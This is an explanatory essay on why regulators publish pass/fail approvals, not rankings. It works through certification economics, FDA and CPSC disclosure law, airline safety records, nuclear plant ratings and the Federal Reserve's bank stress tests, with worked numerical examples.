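Suppose again that quality is spread evenly, and that the certifier charges firms a fee and can test products at no cost. If it publishes exact scores, only products with quality above twice the fee are certified. The best fee is then 0.25, which half the firms pay, so revenue averages 0.125 per firm in the market. If it instead passes everything except the very worst products, buyers will pay about 0.5 for a product that passed and almost nothing for one without a pass. Nearly every firm will therefore pay a fee of almost 0.5, and the certifier earns about four times as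 much. Buyers learn almost nothing, since nearly everything has passed.

Other models of certification give less extreme results. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that a certifier still prefers noisier ratings but cannot take the whole surplus, and that certification still roughly separates above-average products from the rest. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. They also conclude that a monopoly certifier would set a higher standard than sellers would and test fewer products. Their monopolist is therefore stricter than Lizzeri's, though it also has reason to prefer a simple pass. Lizzeri found, however, that competition may lead certifiers to reveal everything.

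These models describe commercial certifiers better than public regulators, who cannot normally keep the money. But even an official who cared only about informing the public might choose an imprecise test. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) compares a profit-seeking certifier with a regulator who wants as much transparency as possible. The regulator prefers a less precise signal because more information then reaches the market.

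Lizzeri's argument also takes quality as fixed. If firms can choose how good to make their products, they have no reason to improve them when almost everyone passes. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) makes this point and notes that the certifier then has to reveal some information to create an incentive.

### Which rating draws the most effort

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026) shows that a certifier seeking the highest average quality can do better by adding a minimum standard than by relying on full publication alone. Full publication encourages better products because buyers then reward every improvement. In the model, firms differ in ability, which only they know, and an abler firm can reach any given quality more cheaply.

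Suppose a product of quality q costs a firm q²/(2θ) to make, where θ is the firm's ability. If buyers see the exact score and pay q, the firm earns most by choosing q = θ. If products below a standard s earn nothing, the firm will meet the standard when the price, s, at least covers the cost, s²/(2θ), which is true when θ ≥ s/2. A standard can therefore push a firm to up to twice the quality it would otherwise choose, but firms with θ below s/2 give up.

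The table gives the average quality in two small industries, counting a firm that gives up as zero.

| Scheme | Abilities 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | Abilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, no standard | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| Standard of 0.6, exact scores above it | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Standard of 0.6, pass or fail only | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Standard of 1.0, with or without scores | 0.750 | 0.500 |

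In the first industry, the best standard is 1.0. The weakest firm gives up and the other three meet the standard exactly, so a bare pass works as well as publishing their scores. In the second industry, a standard of 1.0 would make two of the four firms give up, while a standard of 0.6 keeps them all. Publishing scores matters here, because with only a pass the most capable firm would stop at 0.6 instead of going on to 0.9.

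Xiao proves that for many common distributions of ability, no scheme beats setting a minimum standard and publishing the exact scores of products that meet it. Publishing only a pass does equally well if more able firms are always more numerous than less able ones. When firms of middling ability are scarce, the best scheme can include random disclosure. For example, the certifier might give every compliant product a seal and publish detailed assessments of some of them, chosen at random.

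A drug company can't choose its product's quality as precisely as these firms do. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2026) consider effort whose results depend partly on luck. If effort makes good results more likely, full disclosure induces the most effort. If effort is a gamble, as in research that may end in a breakthrough or a failure, the certifier should group the low scores so that firms aren't penalized for trying. If effort mainly prevents bad outcomes, as maintenance does, the certifier should publish the low scores and group the high ones.

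Much safety work is preventive. A pass alone groups the high scores together, but it also hides which products only just passed. Fear of being named among those products would make firms more careful.

Some effort is also wasteful, because firms can spend money on proving their quality, or on doing well in the test, without improving the product. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) treats every published distinction as a prize that people will work to win. A distinction near the bottom of the scale takes an especially large amount of effort in total, because everyone above it has to do enough to pass it. Merging the lowest scores into one group avoids much of this effort and withholds little information from buyers, since the products in a small group are nearly alike. *Labels* also shows that a limited number of grades is best if very fine distinctions do more harm than good. This is a reason to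 prefer grades to scores, but it doesn't justify putting every product above the pass mark in one group.

None of these models is directly about rankings, though *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) comes closest. In its model, agents work harder when each one's result is published individually than when everyone's results are published together, because the market's view of one agent no longer depends on how the others did. A regulator would find this hard to use, because once it has published each product's score, anyone can compare them.

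### When firms have no choice

If the law requires every firm to take the test, the certifier doesn't need to attract firms. In the example with quality spread evenly, exact scores for every product would leave no error, whereas a bare pass would leave an error of 0.0208. Harbaugh and Rasmusen say that their argument covers only voluntary schemes, and that replacing exact grades with coarse ones in a compulsory scheme would hurt consumers. In 2005 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures on the EnergyGuide label with stars. The commission ran tests and found that consumers learned most from exact information about expected energy costs.

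Approval is less strictly compulsory, because a firm can decide not to develop a product or not to apply, but it can't sell the product without approval. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and applying costs 0.4. In a voluntary scheme that publishes exact scores, a firm with a product of quality 0.5 would rather sell it without a label. Under approval regulation, the firm would apply, because otherwise it could sell nothing, and a published score of 0.5 would earn it more than the cost of applying. Publishing scores would deter a firm only if its product was worth less to buyers than the cost of getting it approved.

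The firm may not know its product's quality in advance, since the trials are partly meant to measure it. Even so, publishing the scores costs the firm nothing on average. Products that pass are worth 0.75 on average, so the firm can expect that price whether buyers pay 0.75 for every product that passes or between 0.5 and 1 depending on the score. Only a risk-averse firm would prefer a pass without a score. A similar concern about risk underlies the Hirshleifer effect, the loss that occurs when early information removes the chance to share risk, which matters more for banks.

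The participation argument therefore can't explain why a regulator with compulsory powers announces only a pass, but it may help explain why the regulator has so little comparative evidence. Many drug companies test a new drug against an existing one even though the FDA does not generally require it. If the agency turned those results into an official ranking, some companies would probably test only against a placebo.

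Testing of advanced AI models is closer to the Energy Star because developers mostly take part voluntarily, including under the current US framework. A developer that expects a middling result might agree to a private test or a simple pass but refuse a published score. But there are only a few leading developers, so a refusal would be easy to notice, and customers might draw the sceptical conclusion that Milgrom describes. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without the developer's permission, just as CNET can review a camera. A promise to publish exact scores is most likely to keep developers away before release, when testers depend on them for access.

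## Law and agency incentives that discourage comparison

The FDA does not have to offer privacy to attract applicants, but US law may stop it from publishing comparisons. The law limits what regulators can disclose and what companies can claim about rival products, though none of the main provisions bans rankings outright. The incentives of officials and firms probably matter more than the law, and FDA officials may see little benefit in publishing comparisons.

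### Trade secrets and trial results

A drug application contains trial results, but also manufacturing details that a competitor could copy. The Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code) makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets, processes or confidential statistical data without legal authorisation. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 301(j) of the federal drug law separately protects any method or process that is a trade secret. In a rule reproduced on FindLaw, the FDA takes the view that both laws protect many of its drug and device reviews from disclosure. According to a Justice Department opinion, section 301(j) exists solely to protect manufacturers, and a manufacturer can waive it.

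Trial results don't easily qualify as trade secrets. The law firm Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018) explains that under FDA regulations, a trade secret must relate directly to the process of making the product. A method of coating a tablet could qualify, but the tablet's effect on blood pressure probably could not. A company could still argue that its results fall into the broader category of confidential commercial information. In a 2019 case under the Freedom of Information Act, the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The law firm Finnegan (2022) cites this test in its account of the FDA's rules.

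The FDA's disclosure regulations are strictest before approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the agency does not reveal that an application exists until it approves the drug, unless the application is already public knowledge. Even if it is, the agency releases no data before approval, although the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) lets the Commissioner publish a summary for a specific purpose, such as an open meeting of outside advisers. These rules would prevent a public comparison of drugs under review, but not of drugs already on sale. In the FDA's public files, Goldberg and colleagues found comparative results for about half of new drugs.

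*The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, a 2020 law review article, argues that the FDA could publish all safety and efficacy data as soon as it approves a drug. Researchers would sign agreements before using the most sensitive data. The article acknowledges that the FDA has usually taken the opposite view and would have to revise its regulations and its reading of some statutes. One of its main examples is Vioxx, a painkiller promoted as safer than aspirin. Later research found signs of heart risks in data that the FDA had held for nearly three and a half years before Merck withdrew the drug.

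Even if the article is wrong about the full data, a ranking would need only summary results, which reveal little about how to make a drug. Trade-secret law therefore better explains why outsiders can't check the FDA's work than why the FDA does not rank drugs.

### When a company may call its drug better

Companies have an incentive to compare their drugs favourably with others, but the FDA restricts how they do it. Section 202.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Prescription Drug Advertising*, treats an advertisement as misleading if it suggests that a drug is safer or more effective than another "in some particular" without substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience. The rule also covers indirect suggestions, including those a company makes by quoting published studies.

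The FDA has interpreted this broadly. Its guide for companies, *Prescription Drug Advertising and Promotional Labeling*, treats even the phrase "drug of choice" as a claim of superiority. According to FDAnews' *Companies Must Focus on Substantial Evidence in Ads, Former FDA Official Says*, the agency sent Pfizer a warning letter for advertising the antipsychotic Geodon as more effective than injected haloperidol, an older drug. Citeline's *US FDA's 'Incremental Step' On Rx Ads* lists a more recent letter about slides suggesting that one contraceptive was safer than other products containing oestrogen.

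In the earlier example, the manufacturer of Drug A could not use the two placebo trials to advertise it as better than Drug B, because the difference between their results could easily be due to chance. It could make that claim if a sound head-to-head trial supported it, and it could claim an advantage on one outcome, such as fewer headaches, without showing that A was better overall.

Section 202.1 applies to advertisements, so it doesn't stop the FDA from publishing its own ranking. But if the FDA placed drug A above drug B based on two placebo trials, A's manufacturer would want to quote the ranking in its advertisements. The FDA would then have to either allow a claim that its own rule forbids or punish the company for repeating what the agency had published. It could avoid this problem by ranking only drugs with good comparative evidence, but in many classes that list would be very short.

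### Naming a manufacturer

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees products such as toys, furniture and household appliances, most of which need no approval. It is therefore not an approval regulator, but section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act makes it unusually hard for the agency to publish information about particular firms (U.S. Code, *Public disclosure of information*).

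Before the CPSC publishes information from which the public could readily identify a manufacturer, it must generally give the firm 15 days' notice, a summary and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is "fair in the circumstances" and serves the purposes of the Act. If the firm disputes a document's accuracy and the CPSC still wants to release it, the firm gets at least five more days to ask a federal court to block publication, which the court may do if the CPSC has not taken the required steps. If the CPSC later finds that it has published misleading information that reflects badly on a product's safety, it must publish a retraction in an equivalent manner.

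Stricter limits apply to the reports that companies must file about possible hazards. The CPSC can generally publish these only if it has begun proceedings over the product, has accepted a settlement, has the company's consent, or has published a finding that public health and safety require disclosure. The law relaxes its limits on disclosure for products that pose an imminent hazard or that the CPSC has reasonable cause to believe violate a safety rule.

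Section 6(b) lets a firm object and sue but usually gives it no veto, so Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, overstates the rule when it describes it as generally requiring the manufacturer's permission. The group's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) makes the more plausible complaint that companies use the process to delay safety information, not to correct errors. In 2008 Congress cut the two notice periods from 30 and 10 days to 15 and 5.

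These duties would weigh more heavily on a ranking than on a warning. The CPSC has to deal with only one manufacturer to warn parents about a dangerous pushchair, but to rank 20 pushchairs from different firms, it would have to notify all 20. The 19 firms that didn't come first could each argue that the test was inaccurate, or that it was unfair to rank a product twelfth because of a one-point difference. The CPSC could probably defend the scores more easily than the ranking.

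The CPSC runs a public database where consumers can report harm from products. The agency may add other information, but the U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database* requires those additions to comply with section 6. Shoppers can count the complaints about each brand, but a safe product that millions of people buy may attract more complaints than a dangerous one that few people buy.

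### Defending a pass and defending a rank

A licence gives a firm a legal right to sell, and the law sets out what the firm must show to get one. If the FDA refuses a drug, it can point to the statutory requirement for substantial evidence of effectiveness, and the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court. No statute sets a standard for ranking arthritis drugs. To rank them, officials would have to decide how much pain relief outweighs a given risk of stomach bleeding. A company whose drug fell a place could dispute that judgement, and it might have lost sales despite meeting every legal requirement.

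To approve a drug, the FDA only has to decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Experts who disagree about how much weight to give each benefit and risk may still agree that three drugs should be approved, but they are much less likely to agree on how to rank them.

Lawsuits may be less of a threat than this suggests, because US courts do not review every piece of official advice. In *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988), respirator makers challenged a government guide that recommended only the most protective of the certified types for asbestos work. They argued that the guide had in effect withdrawn their certification. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge because the guide was only advice and the certificates remained valid. An agency can therefore sometimes recommend one approved product over another without having to defend the choice in court.

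Political risk may deter officials more. If a product they ranked first later injures people, the public will probably blame them more than if they had merely allowed its sale. But if the ranking helps thousands of buyers choose slightly better products, few of those buyers will notice.

After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, passengers wanted to know which airlines were safest. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US airlines, began putting accident and enforcement records online, but it declined to rank the airlines. It argued that all licensed airlines had to meet the same safety standard, and that accidents were too rare for past records to show which airline was safest.

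When fatal crashes are rare, counting them is an unreliable way to rank airlines by safety. Suppose two airlines each make five million flights over a decade, and one averages one fatal crash per five million flights while the other averages two. If crashes occur independently, there is an 18% chance that the safer airline will have more crashes over the decade and a 21% chance that the two will have the same number. A ranking by crashes would therefore fail to put the safer airline first about 39% of the time.

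The argument about a common standard is weaker, because airlines can all meet a minimum and still differ in safety. Shortly before the ValuJet crash, an internal FAA study had compared the accident records of low-cost airlines, and ValuJet's was among the worst. The FAA grounded the airline about five weeks after the crash. The FAA's data could not support a full ranking, but they helped identify one airline that needed attention.

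### Confidence in everything the regulator approves

A regulator might also worry that a ranking would make people distrust the approved products near the bottom. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) examines how approval affects people's beliefs about the products on offer. The paper was a response to a proposal by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, for a commission that would review mortgages and credit cards for safety before lenders could sell them.

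The earlier part of their model showed that a demanding regulator induces firms to run more experiments. The second part follows the people who use the approved products. Each person uses one product at a time, learns from experience how good it is, and switches when another looks sufficiently better. Her estimate of a product's quality after time t is

estimate = (b/v + x/s²) / (1/v + t/s²),

where b is the quality she expected at first, v is the variance of that expectation (how unsure she was), x is the total of her experience so far, and s² measures how much experience varies by chance.

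For example, suppose a patient expects a drug to score 50, her first month on it scores only 30, and s² is 100. If she knew little about the drug beforehand, v might be 400, and her estimate would fall to 34. If the trials required for approval had reduced v to 100, her estimate would fall only to 40. She is more confident in the drug when it has been through the trials, in the sense that one bad month changes her estimate less, even though she expected a score of 50 in both cases.

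Carpenter and colleagues conclude that approval makes people more willing to use products, quicker to switch to better ones and more sensitive to price, even if it does not raise average quality and people don't mind risk. The result about switching is surprising because uncertainty usually makes an untried product more worth trying, since a user can keep it if it turns out well and drop it otherwise. They explain the result partly by assuming that users lose something when they abandon a product. The result is more plausible for patients who fear side effects, since they would prefer a better-known drug anyway.

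The model gives a regulator no reason to avoid rankings. Its users already try products in order of expected quality, best first, so a reliable official ranking would help them. Carpenter and colleagues want test results to reach consumers openly and at low cost, and they complain that advertising and limited disclosure often waste the benefits of approval.

A ranking could do harm if people misread it. Suppose one approved vaccine prevents 90% of infections and another prevents 70%. Someone who refuses the second because it ranks last, and waits months for the first, has no protection in the meantime. An unstable ranking could also weaken trust in the regulator, and the confidence effect in the model depends on that trust. If a drug fell as far in one year as the Sheffield fertility clinic did, perhaps by chance, patients might doubt its approval too. But a regulator could reduce both risks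 by publishing scores with margins of error and making clear that every product on the list had been approved.

### Setting the standard by the best product

Regulators could also use comparison to decide which products may stay on the market. In *Racing to the Top*, a 2013 essay on environmental law, Wagner finds almost no programme that continually adjusts its standard to match the best performers. In 2004 the city of Austin, Texas, discovered that a coal-tar sealant used on car parks was killing an endangered salamander. Other sealants were much less toxic, worked as well and cost the same, and sometimes the same company made both kinds. The US Environmental Protection Agency declined to restrict the toxic version, so the city banned it.

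Wagner blames this kind of outcome partly on the law. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to prove that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" by weighing its costs to society against its benefits. The agency might not look at safer substitutes until it was considering a ban. The EPA spent more than ten years preparing a partial ban on asbestos and compiled a record of over 45,000 pages. A federal appeals court overturned the rule in 1991, in part because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" option. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, so Wagner's account describes the older law on this point.

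Her other explanation is political. Chemical manufacturers have more at stake than the general public and more money to spend on influencing the EPA. When the agency sets a minimum standard, they all benefit from a low one, and those with the worst products complain the loudest. A firm with a safer product gains little by disagreeing with the others, because its product would pass anyway.

Under her proposal, regulators would group products by use and choose several of the best in each group as a benchmark, so that no single firm gained a monopoly. Other manufacturers would have to show that their products met the benchmark. If a product was at least twice as toxic as its competitors and had no offsetting advantage, regulators would presume that it should be phased out. If two products involved trade-offs that were hard to compare, both could stay on the market. Regulators would revise the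 benchmark every few years and give firms time to adapt.

This would need less information than a full ranking, because regulators would only have to identify products that were clearly worse, without ranking the rest. Products with the same use have similar benefits and reach people in similar ways, so regulators could concentrate on toxicity, price and effectiveness. Wagner also expects competition to improve the evidence, because firms with safer products would have a reason to reveal faults in their rivals' products and check their rivals' data.

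Similar rules have had a mixed record. US law requires some pollution limits to reflect the best available technology, but industries have lobbied the EPA to divide each industry into ever smaller groups, which makes the best performer in each group easier to match. Many of the limits still reflect technology from the 1970s and 1980s. Manufacturers of toxic products would have the same incentive to argue, sometimes correctly, that their products had no real competitors. For example, a similar benchmark for drugs might have removed atovaquone if regulators had grouped it with the standard pneumonia treatment.

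### Do firms get the silence they want?

Wagner expects most manufacturers to oppose her proposal because few could be confident of being among the best. The same fear could explain the lack of official rankings. Even a firm with a good product may prefer a system in which everyone passes if it can't be sure where it would rank next year.

Industry opposition may help explain why agencies rarely compare products, but it is not enough to prevent comparisons. Section 6(b) supports this explanation because it gives manufacturers a right to challenge publication and gives shoppers no matching right to demand it. Yet NHTSA gives cars star ratings even though car makers are large and politically powerful. Firms also do not always oppose comparison. In the 1990s, drug companies complained to the FDA about having to prove superiority, while Pfizer and others have tried to advertise superiority that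 they had not proved. They seem to want control over comparisons, and the FDA's advertising rule denies them some of it.

Industry pressure also can't explain the absence of a ranking where the evidence would not support one, so the explanation has to be tested where comparable ratings exist. The US nuclear industry has had such ratings since it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO inspects each plant about every two years and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. Plant managers and chief executives see the ratings, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums, but INPO does not publish them. US bank supervisors also keep their CAMELS ratings of banks confidential.

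Secrecy here suits the plants' owners, who do not want their neighbours to know that a reactor was rated 4. There is also a safety argument for it, because staff may be more open with inspectors if their admissions will not appear in the press. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold reports on plant incidents that INPO had supplied voluntarily and did not normally release.

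INPO's private ratings can still put pressure on managers, since a poor one may raise a plant's insurance costs and embarrass its chief executive in front of industry peers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also publishes its own findings on each plant, using four colours to show how serious they are. But residents cannot check whether INPO judged their local plant more harshly than the Commission did.

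## Bank stress tests publish numbers but no league table

Bank supervisors keep their CAMELS ratings private, but the Federal Reserve, or Fed, publishes stress test results for each of the largest US banks. Every year it estimates how much capital each bank would have left after a severe recession. The estimates all use the same scenario and scale, so the Fed has the common test that drug regulators lack, but it still doesn't rank the banks.

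### From a recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is essentially its shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors measure it against the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the main weights as 0% for Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. A bank with $100 billion of each therefore has $150 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it has $15 billion of common equity tier 1, the highest-quality capital, its capital ratio is 10%.

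The Fed starts the test by writing a scenario, which for 2026 is a global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, with heavy losses in property and corporate debt (Federal Reserve, 2026). It then uses models to project each bank's revenues and losses over nine quarters. Suppose the bank in the example would earn $9 billion before losses and lose $13.5 billion. Ignoring tax and dividends, its capital would fall to $10.5 billion and its capital ratio would fall 3 percentage points to 7%.

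That drop determines how much capital the bank must hold today:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends)

required ratio = 4.5% + buffer + any surcharge

The surcharge applies only to the eight US banks that matter most to the world's financial system. If a year's dividends equal 0.5% of the example bank's risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5% and its required ratio is 8%. Its actual ratio is 10%, so it can pay shareholders up to 2% of those assets, or $3 billion. If its ratio fell below 8%, the rules would limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. A bank that does badly in the test stays open, unlike a drug that fails its trials, which is kept off the market.

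### The order depends on the measure

The 32 banks in the 2026 test would together lose $708 billion, including $203 billion on credit cards, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*. They would earn $719 billion before losses, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Every bank would stay above the 4.5% minimum.

A reader can easily sort the alphabetical list but must first choose a column. The table uses the published figures to rank six of the banks in two ways. An equals sign marks a tie.

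| Bank | Ratio before | Lowest ratio in the recession | Rank by lowest ratio | Fall in ratio (points) | Rank by smallest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Schwab | 30.4% | 32.2% | 1 | −1.8 | 1 |
| UBS Americas | 18.1% | 15.3% | 2 | 2.8 | 24 |
| DB USA | 22.6% | 14.4% | 3 | 8.2 | 32 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 14.6% | 12.6% | 6 | 2.0 | 18= |
| Wells Fargo | 10.6% | 9.2% | 27= | 1.4 | 14 |
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | 32 | 4.5 | 31 |

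DB USA, the American arm of Deutsche Bank, ranks last by how far its capital ratio falls but third by the ratio it has left, because it starts with so much capital. A depositor would probably care most about what remains, while a supervisor setting the buffer looks at the fall. Ranking banks by loan losses would give another order. Synchrony, a credit card lender, would lose 20.7% of its loans, the highest rate of any bank, but its capital ratio would fall by only 0.1 points because its cards also earn so much.

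Many banks' results are also close together. Thirteen of the 32 have lowest ratios between 9.2% and 10.3%, and three of them tie at 9.7%. A small change to one of the Fed's models could reorder the middle of the table without any bank becoming safer or riskier.

### From an emergency test to an annual rule

The Fed and other US supervisors ran the first of these tests in early 2009, when investors could not tell which large banks would survive the financial crisis. They tested 19 banks and published results for each one, including projected losses by type of asset and any shortfall in capital (Dogra and Rhee, 2017). Ten banks needed about $75 billion in total and had six months to raise it. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't find private investors, which made it much safer to name the weak banks.

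From 2011 the Fed also reviewed large banks' plans for dividends and buybacks, and could object to them. This came close to approval regulation as Carpenter and his co-authors define it, because the tests were compulsory and the Fed had a veto, though only over payments to shareholders. In 2014 the Fed objected to the plans of five out of 30 banks. Only one of the five, Zions, had too little capital in the hypothetical recession. Citigroup and the other three had enough, but the Fed found weaknesses in how they planned their capital, which a ranking by capital ratio would not have shown.

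The Fed began phasing out qualitative objections in 2019, and in 2020 it replaced the numerical pass mark with the stress capital buffer. A bank that does poorly now normally faces a higher capital requirement instead of a public failure.

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's test, also dropped its pass mark. In its 2011 test, banks needed a ratio of 5% to pass. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with more than 10%, and governments had to rescue it about three months later. In 2016 the authority published figures for 51 banks with no pass mark, for national and European supervisors to use in their reviews of each bank. The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena had the lowest result, a ratio below zero. Without a pass mark, readers had little except the other banks' results to judge a bank by, so dropping it may have encouraged them to make the ranking that the authority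 did not publish.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

US banks have long complained that their requirements jump from year to year and that they cannot see how the Fed calculates them. The Federal Reserve (2019) agreed to publish much more about its models, but the banks also wanted a say in them. In December 2024 the Fed promised further changes in an announcement titled *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework of administrative law*, and banking groups sued it that month. The Federal Reserve (2025) then asked for comments on its models, its scenario design and the scenarios for 2026.

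*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's two latest results. Until then, the 2026 figures have less effect than they appear to, because the Fed voted in February to keep the existing buffers while it considered comments. Fed governor Michael Barr dissented from the February decision. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected to "outdated" buffers and said he would rather use the new test's results.

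The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Averaging two years of results would do roughly that on its own if the swings were random. The requirement would change each year by half the difference between the latest result and the one from two years before, instead of by the full difference between the latest result and last year's. If a single result is too erratic to set a bank's capital requirement, it is also a poor basis for ranking the bank 14th rather than 18th.

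The Levy Economics Institute points out that averaging is less helpful when results follow a trend. The projected fall in the banks' combined capital ratio shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, mainly because high interest rates raised their projected revenues. High rates also reduce the market value of the bonds and loans that banks hold, and capital ratios record only part of that loss. The Fed's scenario assumes that rates fall in a recession. If rates stayed high, some banks that look strong might do badly, and averaging would delay the rise in their capital requirements. The banks' order might also change, since some face more interest-rate risk than others.

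### Should banks see the test in advance?

A regulator can publish banks' stress test scores without fully disclosing the models behind them, as the Fed did for years.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) studies what happens when a regulator reveals its model. If banks know that the model assigns a 4% loss to a type of loan that would lose 10% in a recession, they have a reason to buy those loans, because the test will understate the risk. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

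Secrecy can also discourage good lending. A bank might want to lend to small firms and expect to lose 6% on those loans in a recession. If it fears that the secret model uses 12%, it may turn away good borrowers to avoid a bad result. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can correct this by making the test easier. In the published version of their paper, they say partial disclosure can still be worthwhile when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little damage.

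Barr opposed public comment on the models because he expected it to make the tests stagnate. Supporters of public comment respond, according to the risk managers' association GARP (2026), that supervisors can watch for suspicious changes in banks' portfolios during their regular examinations. That would help if one bank bought heavily into an asset whose risk the models underestimate. A modest shift by all 32 banks would be harder to deal with, and would leave them all exposed to the same mistake. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, Barr would prefer to make the test non-binding and raise the minimum requirement. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test, but they would also have less reason to take a bad result seriously.

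### Ratings that banks may not reveal

CAMELS ratings cover some of what the stress test leaves out. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (access to cash) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners have traditionally scored each from 1, the best, to 5, and given the bank an overall rating on the same scale. They rely on internal documents and their own judgement as well as figures from the accounts.

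A depositor would also interpret the two kinds of result differently, because a stress test concerns a hypothetical recession, while a poor liquidity rating could mean that the bank would struggle to pay people who asked for their money this week. The economist Edward Prescott has argued that disclosure would make it harder for supervisors to collect good information. INPO's defenders make a similar argument about nuclear plants.

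Keeping supervisory ratings confidential did not prevent the run on Silicon Valley Bank. In 2022 supervisors privately rated its parent company's governance and controls deficient. In March 2023 the bank announced a loss on its bond holdings, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Publishing the rating might only have brought the run forward. But if depositors and shareholders had known earlier, when the bank was in less trouble, its managers would have been under more pressure to fix the problems.

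### When information arrives too early

A more general argument for secrecy is the Hirshleifer effect, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971. Suppose a storm will destroy one of two farmers' crops, each worth $100, and neither farmer knows whose. They can agree to share the loss and lose $50 each. If a forecaster announces which farm the storm will hit before they do, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree, and the other loses the full $100. The forecast prevents the farmers from insuring each other without reducing their total loss.

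In *Stress tests and information disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) apply the idea to a regulator that knows more about banks than investors do. In a simplified example, each of ten banks must raise 1.0 by selling its assets to investors, or it will fail. Five have assets worth 1.4 and five have assets worth 0.5. Investors can't tell the banks apart, so they pay the average value of whatever group the regulator puts a bank in.

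| What the regulator publishes | What investors pay | Banks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 for every bank | 0 |
| Every bank's value | 1.4 for the strong banks, 0.5 for the weak | 5 |
| "Pass" for five strong and four weak banks, "fail" for one weak bank | 1.0 for a pass, 0.5 for a fail | 9 |

If the regulator publishes nothing, the weak banks pull the average just below the required 1.0 and all the banks fail. If it publishes every score, only the strong banks survive. If it gives five strong banks and four weak ones the same pass, all nine survive. Each strong bank has 0.4 more than it needs and each weak bank has 0.5 less, so the strong banks' total surplus of 2.0 is just enough to cover the four weak ones. Publishing scores or a ranking for the nine would break up the group, because investors would see which four were at the bottom.

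The best disclosure policy depends on the condition of the banks. If the weak banks' assets were worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, the average would be 1.05, and all ten banks would survive if the regulator disclosed nothing. Goldstein and Leitner's 2015 version of the paper, *Stress tests and information disclosure*, found that no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times. The 2018 version sets out when the regulator should disclose everything, nothing, or only whether a bank is above or below a cutoff, and finds that some cases need more complicated rules.

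The example depends on the strong assumptions that the regulator knows every value exactly, investors have no other information, and the strong banks cannot refuse to sell. If the strong banks knew their own strength and could refuse any price below 1.2, the pass group could include only one weak bank, for an average of 1.25, and six banks would survive instead of nine. Strong banks would also like to prove that their assets are worth 1.4. The regulator would have to stop them, because such proof would start the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom describe. This may be one reason banks aren't allowed to reveal their own CAMELS ratings. If the banks rated 1 could advertise it, investors would become suspicious of every bank that didn't.

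The regulator doesn't have to lie. Investors who understand the rule pay 9.0 in total for assets worth 9.0, so they lose nothing on average. But an ordinary depositor would probably take "pass" to mean that a bank is sound, and four of the nine that pass are not. The regulator would also have to fail only one of five identical weak banks and would have trouble justifying that choice in court.

The pass scheme also weakens banks' incentive to improve. With full disclosure, a weak bank that becomes strong goes from certain failure to certain survival. In the pass scheme, a weak bank already has a four-in-five chance of surviving, so its managers have much less reason to improve it. The scheme is also fragile. If investors suspected that the regulator had passed the fifth weak bank too, they would pay only 0.95 and every bank would fail. A case like Dexia's, where a bank passes and then collapses,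 could easily create that suspicion.

A more honest solution is to add new capital. The five weak banks are short by 2.5 in total. If the government could provide that much, the regulator could publish every value and all ten banks would survive. The US authorities did something similar in 2009, when they named the banks with shortfalls and promised to provide any capital that private investors didn't.

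### Runs and other costs of disclosure

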